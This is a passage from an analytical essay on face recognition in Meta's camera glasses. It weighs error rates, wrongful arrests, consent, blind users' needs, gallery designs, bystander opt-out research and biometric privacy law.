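With 500 contacts, the wearer would see a wrong name for about one in 2,000 strangers, or one in 200 among the group the software handles worse. One wearer might hardly notice, but if seven million wearers each passed 100 strangers a day with the software running, they would see a total of 350,000 false matches a day at the lower rate.

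With a billion people in the gallery, the software would find about a thousand wrong matches for every face, making it useless at that threshold. To return to the error level of the 500-person gallery, Meta would have to raise the threshold until only about one in two trillion comparisons produced a false match.

Multiplying by ten is not extravagant. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk he gave in June, showed one current algorithm's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35. At a single threshold, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 for Polish men and 1 in 1,550 for Ghanaian men, a factor of about 15. (Both rates are much higher than one in a million because NIST had set a looser threshold.)

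The formula does not fit every product. Some search algorithms do not compare the new face with each stored one separately, or they adjust the scores to suit the gallery. According to NIST, some of these keep their false match rates roughly constant as the gallery grows. For them, the table's billion-person row would be far too pessimistic.

### Thresholds, light and distance

A stricter threshold means fewer false matches but more misses, because two photos of the same person never produce identical faceprints. A friend whose photo scores 0.65 is identified at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7. Designers have to decide which error matters more. A blind wearer might accept an occasional wrong name to avoid missing friends, while the strangers who are misidentified would prefer the stricter setting.

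Most systems use one threshold for everybody because the person's identity is not known in advance. If designers base the threshold on the average error rate, groups with higher rates get more false matches than the designers intended. NIST recommends choosing the threshold to suit the group with the most false matches, which protects that group but causes more missed matches for everyone.

Users can undo a carefully chosen match threshold if the product lets them change it. Grother gave the example of a police search in the style of Clearview AI, which sells face search to police. The search returns nothing at a threshold of 45, so the operator lowers it to 42 and gets two leads, though the evidence is no better than before.

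Poor pictures mainly cause misses. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives examples of weak light on dark skin, too much light on fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or very short person. Glasses would often take poor pictures because their wearers walk around and the people they look at are not posing. A face across the street may also cover only a few dozen pixels.

Bad pictures don't reliably protect strangers, however. Grother showed that very low resolution and a turned head can also raise the false match rate, so a system may give a blurred face the wrong name instead of no name. He also put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million people, and current algorithms picked him out from a full-profile photo taken ten years later.

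False matches occur even with perfect portraits, because some people's faces are too similar for the software to tell apart. The 2019 team did not test pictures from the internet or from surveillance video, so its results may not hold for cameras in glasses.

### Wrongful arrests

In 2024 the ACLU knew of at least seven cases in which police in the United States had wrongly arrested someone after a false match, nearly all involving Black people. By June 2026 there were 15 known cases, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Most of those arrested were Black. The fifteenth, Robert Dillon, is white, and he is suing several law enforcement agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

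Other counts are lower. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. All of these counts are minimums, because a person may never learn that a face search led to their arrest. Nobody has published the number of searches police make, so the cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

The first case to become widely known was that of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area. In 2018 a thief took watches from a Detroit shop. State police ran a still from the security video through a face search, which returned Williams's old driver's license photo. Detectives put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and she picked him. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When they questioned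 him, he held the still up beside his own face to show that it was someone else. He was released on bond, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The lineup added little to the software's match, because the software had picked the person in the gallery who most resembled the thief. A witness comparing him with a few ordinary strangers was likely to choose him too. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* describes how officers who have been shown a face tend to look for evidence that confirms the match and neglect evidence against it.

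Some people lose far more than 30 hours to a false match. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that her complaint alleges police treated the match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest.

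The arrests of Black people are less clearly a result of the errors NIST measured than the signatories claim. Many police searches set no minimum similarity score, and the software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, all 50 are wrong, whatever their race. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that differences in false match rates are "immaterial" to this kind of search and that what matters is how people judge the candidates. The racial pattern in the arrests may therefore be due as much to whose photos police keep and how detectives treat a Black suspect as to the algorithm.

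### When the wearer is wrong

A wearer cannot jail anyone, so most of a wearer's mistakes would do less harm than a police officer's, and many would end with an apology for greeting the wrong person. But an officer who relies on a match has to answer to a court. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who had allegedly relied only on a match to identify him as a check fraud suspect. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank at the time. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

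No such rule requires a wearer to check a name before acting on it. A court might hold him liable for defamation or assault, but only if the victim found out who he was and what name the glasses had given him. A police search usually leaves a file that a defense lawyer can ask for, while the only record of a wearer's mistake might be a notice on his own phone.

The nearest parallel is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. Its staff acted on the alerts at once. According to FAS, bad matches led them to confront customers, ban some from stores and search an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission found higher false match rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Millions of wearers would be much harder for a regulator to supervise than a single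 company.

A false match can harm two people. The wearer might follow or threaten a passer-by he mistakes for someone else, and the person whose name appears can be harmed even though she may be miles away. If a protester outside an abortion clinic published a list of the names his glasses gave him, a teacher who had never been there could be on it. She would have trouble proving that she wasn't the woman in the picture, especially to people who already believed the list. If her employer saw it and stopped trusting her, she might never learn why.

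These dangers depend heavily on whose faces are in the gallery. People are good at recognizing those they know well, and Grother thinks they may be better at it than software. If the glasses labeled a stranger as the wearer's sister, a sighted wearer would ignore the label. A blind wearer could not check by looking but could ask, "Is that you, Ana?" When the gallery contains strangers, the wearer has no memory to check the name against, and comparing an unfamiliar face with a profile photo is much harder than most people think. An immigration agent would have the same difficulty, as suggested by the two wrong names the agents' own app gave one woman.

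### Whether both objections can be right

The signatories call the technology "unreliable" and also warn that agents could use it for "more intensive and accurate surveillance" of protesters. One product can cause both kinds of harm. Suppose 1,000 people walk past a wearer and 100 of them are in the gallery. The glasses miss 10 of those and name the other 90 correctly, so those 90 lose their anonymity. The glasses also harm two of the remaining 900 people by giving them the wrong names.

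In the 2019 mugshot tests, Black people had more false matches than white people but the lowest miss rates of any group. The software was more likely to match them to someone else and less likely to miss them when they were in the gallery. The team cautioned that the low miss rates might reflect how much time had passed between the photos. In the border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more misses.

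A stricter threshold would partly meet both objections, since the glasses would give fewer wrong names and fewer right ones. It would also make them less useful to wearers who want help recognizing people. Better software, by contrast, reduces both false matches and misses. The two people given wrong names would no longer be misidentified, but the glasses would now name all 100 people in the gallery.

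If face recognition were perfectly accurate, only the objection to being identified would remain. That objection would be somewhat stronger, because a man identified outside a gay bar through someone's glasses could no longer say the match was a mistake. EFF, which signed the letter, has long held this view about police use. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates EFF's position that the technology is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not".

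The errors are still a good reason to object to a particular product, especially if its maker has not published error rates for different groups, but they are a poor basis for a permanent ban. Some developers have already made the differences in error rates between groups small, and Meta could license one of their algorithms.

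## Whether any safeguard would be enough

The signatories hold that no design change, opt-out or gradual safeguard could make face recognition in the glasses acceptable, so a brighter recording light or a smaller gallery would not satisfy them. A single acceptable design would refute this claim, but if it is true, there is no need to argue about the details of NameTag.

### Consent, secrecy, permanence and habit

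The text of the letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts contains three of the premises its argument needs, though it does not set out the argument in steps. The letter says that bystanders cannot consent, that they cannot tell when someone is using the glasses against them, and that the consequences are irreversible. Academic critics of face recognition add that wide use would make scanning strangers seem normal.

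The premise about consent is hard to dispute. Suppose 99 percent of people would agree to a scan and a train carriage holds 50 passengers. The chance that all 50 would agree is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, so about four carriages in ten would contain somebody who objects. If 90 percent of people would agree, almost every carriage would contain an objector. The glasses would have to scan people's faces to identify those who object.

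This shows that some people will not have consented to the scan, but it doesn't show that the scan does them much harm. If a phone computes a stranger's faceprint, finds no match and deletes it within a second, nobody has learned anything about her. People look at strangers without permission all the time. The premise is much stronger when the glasses name the stranger or the phone keeps her faceprint, as the version of NameTag that WIRED found would have done.

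Secrecy is a problem because most remedies start with a complaint. A woman can object or walk away when she sees a phone pointed at her, but she doesn't notice when someone's glasses identify her. Meta could notify people whenever glasses recognized them, but only if it had a way to contact them, and each notice would tell the recipient something about where the wearer had been. A blind wearer might not want everyone she passes to know that. A monthly count without times or places would reveal less about her, but it would also be less useful to someone being stalked.

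Meta can delete faceprints, but it cannot make a wearer forget a name, and nobody can replace their face. A survivor of abuse whose former husband has found her may have to move again, even if Meta then deletes her faceprint. How much this matters depends on the gallery, the set of faces the glasses can recognize. If the glasses only remind a man of his colleague's name, there is usually no harm to undo.

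Even harmless uses of a friends-only version could accustom people to face scanning and make it easier for Meta to later expand the set of faces the glasses can recognize. This premise counts most against a friends-only version, and it is also the hardest to test.

### Woodrow Hartzog on consent and normalization

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, has argued for years that consent is the wrong test for face recognition. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), he and the philosopher Evan Selinger start from "obscurity", the protection people have when information about them is hard to find or put together. A woman's face and name may both be public, but she keeps some privacy as long as connecting them takes effort.

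Hartzog and Selinger argue that people can't validly consent to losing their obscurity, partly because nobody can foresee what others will do with a faceprint years later, and partly because each person's consent affects everyone else. Every customer who agrees helps the technology spread, so people who refused lose their obscurity too.

Hartzog, Selinger and Johanna Gunawan argue in *Privacy Nicks* (2024) that normalization happens because the law reacts to large intrusions but mostly ignores small ones, so people get used to the small ones one at a time. American courts often ask what privacy people reasonably expect, so growing used to intrusions can lower people's legal protection. On this view, a feature that only names friends could still do damage by teaching everyone to expect face scanning.

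There is some evidence that wearers get used to camera glasses while bystanders do not. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers in China and 293 people who answered as bystanders. Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses worried less about bystanders' privacy, but bystanders worried just as much however familiar they were. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show that familiarity reduced wearers' worry. People who worry less may be keener to buy the glasses. The questions were mainly about recording, not about naming strangers.

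The number of wearers is growing quickly. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market research showing that worldwide shipments in the second half of 2025 were 139 percent higher than a year earlier.

But the history of face recognition also suggests that a limit can last for a long time, at least while regulators and customers are watching. Many millions of people have unlocked their phones with their faces since 2017 without coming to accept that strangers may identify them by name. Facebook offered Tag Suggestions for nine years and never publicly extended the feature from friends to strangers. Google refused to approve face recognition apps for its Glass headset in 2013. These cases don't show that Meta would keep such a limit, since by 2026 it was considering a gallery of everyone with a public account.

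### What blind people would gain

Blind people have the strongest claim to the feature. To learn who is in a room, a blind person has to wait for voices or ask, and asking is awkward in a library and doesn't work well in a loud restaurant. One blind woman told researchers that she and her blind husband had agreed to meet inside the door of a mall. They went in separately and didn't find each other until a passer-by told her he was about ten feet away.

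She was one of eight people interviewed for *A Face Recognition Application for People with Visual Impairments* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a study by researchers from Cornell Tech and Facebook. All eight said they had a right to know who was around them, because sighted people always know.

The team then built Accessibility Bot, which ran in Facebook Messenger on a phone. The user pointed the camera and heard how many faces were in view. A double tap sent the picture to a server, which named people from left to right. The bot recognized only the user's 200 closest Facebook friends, and only those who had Tag Suggestions turned on. It called everyone else an "unknown person". The system discarded the picture afterwards.

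Six legally blind people used the bot in their daily lives for a week. The four with some remaining sight found it helpful. The two who were totally blind struggled to aim the phone and mostly did not find the bot useful, although one grew more positive about it late in the week. On average, the six estimated that the bot was right 63 percent of the time, whereas the software had scored above 97 percent on a standard set of photos. The researchers could not measure the bot's actual accuracy because they did not collect the participants' pictures, which showed people who had not joined the study.

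The study is small, and Facebook employed some of the researchers, but it is useful for design. Camera glasses might fix the worst problem, since they point wherever the wearer's head is turned. Most of the six participants also said they would prefer something less noticeable than a phone. But all six disliked the double tap, a safeguard the team had added to reassure bystanders that nobody was scanning them by accident. It slowed the bot down and blurred the pictures for the people the bot was meant to help.

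The gallery limited to friends was more popular. One participant, Peter, said it would probably "take care of the privacy issue". Another, Anne, wanted to add people who were not on Facebook. The eight interviewees mostly wanted to find people they knew, though one hoped to recognize well-known people at events and introduce herself.

Some blind people already had such help. Zhao and colleagues mention OrCam, a camera that clips onto glasses, and Seeing AI, a Microsoft phone app. Both can name people the user has photographed and labeled. These enrolled contacts are the same kind of gallery that Bosworth described in July, so blind people can get most of the benefit without a gallery of strangers. Meta's advantage would be price and convenience, because millions of people already own its glasses.

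Blind wearers would also keep many uses of the glasses if Meta dropped face recognition altogether, because those uses don't require identifying anyone. Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) describes Donald Overton, an Army veteran blinded in Iraq, who uses the glasses to find his way through airports and read restaurant menus. Techwalla's *Meta Smart Glasses for Blind People Face Serious Privacy Tradeoffs* reports that veterans' blind rehabilitation centers use the glasses.

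Organizations of blind people disagree about Meta's plan. The president of the National Federation of the Blind told the Times he would support offering face recognition at the group's conference. In Britain, the Royal National Institute of Blind People welcomes the glasses but does not want Meta to use it to deflect criticism. *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) reports that the American Foundation for the Blind has said the glasses help blind people "only by coincidence". Aboulafia runs the disability rights project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington.

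Aboulafia calls Meta's abandoned plan to launch NameTag at a conference for the blind a "Trojan horse", because it would have used a sympathetic group to introduce a feature meant for everybody. The memo makes this suspicion reasonable, but blind people's need for the feature doesn't depend on Meta's motives. Her better point is that blind people are bystanders too. They can't see the recording light, and disabled people are more likely than others to experience stalking and violence from partners.

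The signatories should have addressed blind users, because a complete ban on face recognition in Meta's wearables would deny blind people the ability to recognize others by their faces, which sighted people already have.

### Four possible galleries

Whether a safeguard is enough depends mostly on whom the glasses can name. Meta has considered matching faces against collections of several sizes, and I-XRAY used the largest of all, the open web.

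One safeguard would be to let the glasses name only people the wearer has added. Strangers at a clinic, a protest or a bar would stay anonymous to the wearer, which would remove most of the harms in the letter. The remaining harms involve people who have already met. An abuse survivor's former husband may have saved her face while they lived together, his cousin's glasses may recognize her in a supermarket, and an immigration agent may save the face of a woman who films raids.

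Meta could reduce these harms by requiring each contact to agree on her own phone and letting her withdraw at any time. The agent then couldn't enroll the protester without her consent, and the survivor could remove herself from the cousin's glasses. An abuser might still force his wife to agree, and she might not dare to withdraw until she had left him. Children and elderly parents without phones would need another way to agree. The wearer's phone would also have to delete strangers' faceprints immediately instead of putting them in a pending folder.

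**Opt-in accounts.** Anyone wearing the glasses could identify only people who have chosen to be recognizable, such as salespeople at a trade fair. Immigrants, clinic patients and survivors in hiding would mostly stay out. But the choice may not stay free. An employer could require staff to join, or Meta could turn the setting on by default, as Facebook did with Tag Suggestions. Meta would also have to check that people enroll their own faces. Otherwise, a stalker could open an account with his victim's photos and be notified when other people's glasses recognized her.

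If the glasses matched faces against all public accounts, the wearer could name strangers, including a survivor's new partner or a woman who has refused to give a man her number. Agents could identify immigrants who are not in any government face database, and protesters' accounts might reveal their politics and friends. People could make their accounts private, but they would first have to learn that the glasses use public ones, and many need a public account for work.

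With open search of the web, the glasses can name anyone whose face appears on a page the search engine has collected, even if someone else posted the picture. A survivor who has closed her accounts might still appear in a charity's photo album. Opting out protects her least with this kind of search, because she would have to do it with each search engine separately.

| Gallery | Remaining risk to survivors | Remaining risk to immigrants and protesters | Remaining risk to other people |
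|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled contacts | Recognition by the abuser or by old acquaintances | An agent recognizes someone he has saved before | Phones process strangers' faces without naming them |
| Opt-in accounts | An abuser pressures her to join or enrolls her himself | Small, unless joining stops being voluntary | Employers press staff to join; the glasses mistake outsiders for members |
| Public accounts | Wearers identify her or the people around her | Agents name people missing from government galleries and see who their friends are | Strangers can name women they film and patients at clinics |
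| Open web | As above, and through other people's photos | As above, and through news and event photos | Even people with no accounts can lose their anonymity |

The "red line" claim is convincing for the two larger galleries, because their purpose is to name strangers and a safeguard that reliably prevented this would remove the feature. The claim is much less convincing for a gallery of confirmed contacts, especially if the phone immediately deletes every other face. That version would still process strangers' faces without consent, but it is hard to name a serious harm that results from this alone.

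The signatories could answer that Meta would not keep to the narrow version. The software WIRED found could have received a new gallery from Meta's servers, so a buyer who trusts today's version has no guarantee about next year's. This is a good argument against relying on Meta's word, but it does not show that every design is unacceptable, because an outside audit or an enforceable promise could address it. Restricting the feature to blind users would also limit its use, but Meta would then have to ask people to prove they are blind.

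### Letting bystanders refuse

Researchers have looked for ways to let strangers refuse face recognition without first giving anyone their faceprint. This is difficult because a list of people who have opted out would have to contain their faceprints, and the glasses would have to scan everyone to find out who was on it.

*BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) avoids such a list by having bystanders signal the camera, which then blurs their faces before storing or transmitting the video. The researchers built three versions on an ordinary phone. In the simplest, the bystander swipes a hand across their face. The camera responds in about 160 milliseconds, but only within three meters. Two people walking toward each other cover that distance in about a second, so the bystander would have only that long to recognize the glasses and make the gesture.

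Another version uses a small tag that sends a radio signal. It works in any light and doesn't require the bystander to do anything conspicuous, but it takes about two seconds and needs special hardware. A blinking LED pin falls between the two in cost and range. The system also checks that a signal comes from the person whose face it would blur, so that no one else can switch off that person's protection.

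All three versions work only if the wearer's device responds to the signal. A man who wants to film women covertly will not choose glasses that do if he can buy others. The tag also puts the burden on the bystander, and a survivor might reasonably ask why she should have to carry one because someone else bought a camera.

Other designs protect everyone without needing a signal from them. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) covers each person's whole body with a gray rectangle as the glasses capture the picture, because software can recognize people by their build and walk even when it can't see their faces. The system encrypts the original pixels, and a trusted outside party could release the key if the person agreed. In tests, software that tried to identify people by their outlines did no better than guessing.

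The system also sends a simplified record of people's movements to a server, which replaces the rectangles with artificial figures. Software trained to identify people from that record succeeded 26 percent of the time, down from 90 percent without protection. Anyone the detector misses stays visible. The team ran its prototype on a small hobby computer instead of real glasses, and assumed that nobody tampers with the glasses' own software.

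If the glasses masked everybody, a blind person couldn't use them to find a friend. They could mask everyone except confirmed contacts, but they would have to compute a faceprint for each person to pick out the contacts. The glasses could keep that faceprint on the device and delete it within a fraction of a second, which seems a fair compromise.

Wang and colleagues also asked ten pairs, each with a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer, to rate twelve such protections. All had serious drawbacks. If signals are loud enough for bystanders to notice, they disrupt conversations. Tools for refusing leave the work to the bystander. Automatic blurring takes control away from the wearer. Systems that trace misuse require people to identify themselves, which reduces their privacy in another way. The researchers recommend different rules for different places, with automatic protection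 in settings such as gyms. That could help in a clinic's waiting room but not on the public sidewalk outside.

### Rivals, phones and free speech

Meta first replied to the letter by saying that competitors already offer face recognition. A phone with a face search engine can do it too, as Andy Stone said of the Harvard project. Both points are partly true, and they show that abandoning NameTag would not end the naming of strangers. But someone with a phone has to decide to search for a particular person, take the picture and upload it. Glasses could reduce that to a glance, and many more people will identify strangers if it takes no effort.

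Another objection is that a ban on one company would only send customers to another. Aboulafia notes that Snap launched smart glasses in the summer of 2026 and that Google has announced its own. The objection has some historical support. Google and Facebook both withheld tools for naming strangers, and smaller companies such as PimEyes later sold similar ones. But almost nobody the Harvard students spoke to had heard of PimEyes. When the large companies held back, the technology arrived years later and reached fewer people. Meta's glasses are also by far the most popular, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). Few rivals have a comparable collection of named faces.

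The objection does show that a letter to one company isn't enough, because only a law would bind Google, Snap and any later competitor. The coalition's demand about legislation falls short of such a law because it concerns only users' consent.

Some people would argue that such a law violates free speech. Several US appeals courts have recognized a right to film police officers in public, and the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech. A wearer could say he is only looking at what is in front of him and learning a fact about it.

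The reply is that computing a faceprint goes beyond looking. A law can leave people free to see, film and publish while still requiring consent before they measure someone's face to identify them. An Illinois judge took a similar view in 2021, in a lawsuit the ACLU filed in 2020 against Clearview AI over its face database. Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its faceprints. The judge agreed that they had some protection but held that Illinois could still require consent. This was one trial court's ruling about a company that sold searches, and courts might be more sympathetic to a blind man who stores his friends' faceprints so that he can recognize them.

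The First Amendment is no obstacle to the letter's main demand, because it restricts the government and the signatories are asking a company to change its plans.

### What the law requires

The United States has no general federal law on biometric privacy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its 2019 order gives it some extra power over Meta. In February EPIC (2026) asked the commission to step in, calling the planned feature "likely unlawful". The commission has not publicly announced a case over NameTag.

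Illinois has the strongest state law. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private entity to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The person scanned doesn't have to be a customer, so the act can apply to bystanders, although SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026) argues that no law protects them. The act's definition of a private entity includes individuals, so a wearer could in theory be liable.

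*Barnett v. Apple* (2022) makes the legal protection less certain. In that case, an Illinois appeals court held that Apple had not collected the faceprints and fingerprints that customers stored on their own phones. Meta could make the same argument about matching faces on a wearer's phone, but the argument would be weaker if Meta computed the gallery of faceprints itself and sent it to the phone.

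The other decision, *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), involved a man who had never used Facebook but whose friends had uploaded photos of him. A federal appeals court agreed that the Illinois law can protect people without accounts, but it ruled against him because the numbers Facebook computed from his face could not identify him and existed for only a fraction of a second. A design that immediately deletes strangers' faceprints might therefore be lawful in Illinois, while a pending folder would be much riskier for Meta.

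Texas requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing their faceprints for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Under an amendment that took effect in January 2026, a picture's presence on the internet does not by itself count as consent unless the person pictured made it public. Meta might use that exception to defend a gallery of public accounts, but it would not cover photos that other people posted. The consent rule probably doesn't apply to a private wearer with no commercial purpose.

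European rules are stricter. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless they explicitly consent or one of a few other exceptions applies. The regulation doesn't apply to purely personal activities, but in *Ryneš* (2014) the EU's highest court refused that exemption to a homeowner whose security camera filmed the public street, so it may not cover someone wearing the glasses in public. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. That rules out open web search, but it is less clear whether it would stop Meta from using photos on its own platforms.

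Britain has kept similar data protection rules. In *Would you want to know if someone was recording you right now?* (2026), the law firm CMS asks whether a wearer could count as a data controller, the person legally responsible for how data is used. If so, wearers would owe duties to every bystander, and a regulator would probably struggle to enforce those duties against millions of people.

The proposals of 2026 mostly address problems other than face recognition in consumer glasses. A bill that Senator Markey and others introduced in February would stop ICE and CBP from using face recognition. In May the city council of Syracuse, New York, was due to vote on a ban on biometric surveillance by businesses open to the public, according to IBIA's *Speed Read* (2026). A British amendment announced in February would make platforms remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours, but most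 pickup videos show women fully dressed. None of these would stop a private wearer from identifying a stranger, and no law specifically on face recognition in consumer glasses appears to have passed in the United States in 2026.

### What the public thinks

On March 3, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked people in Britain whether they would support banning smart glasses that have cameras and internet connections from public spaces. Forty-nine percent supported a ban and 30 percent opposed it, according to a YouGov post reproduced in SOFX's *BBC Investigation Exposes Smart Glasses Filming Scheme With Pay-to-Remove Footage Demand* (2026).

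Such a ban would go further than the letter, because it would cover glasses that cannot recognize anyone, including those that read menus to blind people. The question did not mention face recognition or blind users, so the answers can't show how either would affect support. In February, 70 percent of 6,444 British adults told YouGov that it should be illegal to film strangers in public and share the video without their consent. Much of the hostility to the glasses may therefore be about filming.

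Many people in Britain accept face recognition when the police use it. In Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, 64 percent supported government plans for 40 more vans that scan faces in town centers to find wanted criminals, and 17 percent opposed them. The public doesn't seem to reject face scanning on principle, and its support seems to depend on who is scanning and why.

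Only 22 percent of the 7,972 British adults YouGov (2025) surveyed in September 2025 were very or fairly interested in buying smart glasses. But opposition does not always lead to action. Holder's petition to Parliament against recording glasses, *Introduce an immediate ban on the sale and promotion of smart glasses*, had 8,279 signatures in September 2026, fewer than the 10,000 needed for a government response.

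Americans who discussed the subject at length were more relaxed about it. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford reported on forums in the United States and India in which people considered rules for AI wearables before giving their opinions. American participants preferred to let individuals decide how to use the devices in public, while Indian participants slightly preferred government rules. In both countries, the most popular idea was to give users control over when their devices process their surroundings and capture data. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* shows that the forums were Meta's own. The result is also weak evidence of what people would want as bystanders, because the controls were for the wearer.

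The American participants also wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules. Ars Technica reports that schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues have begun to ban smart glasses. The organizers of DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, reportedly banned them in 2026 without exceptions and told people with prescription smart glasses to bring another pair.
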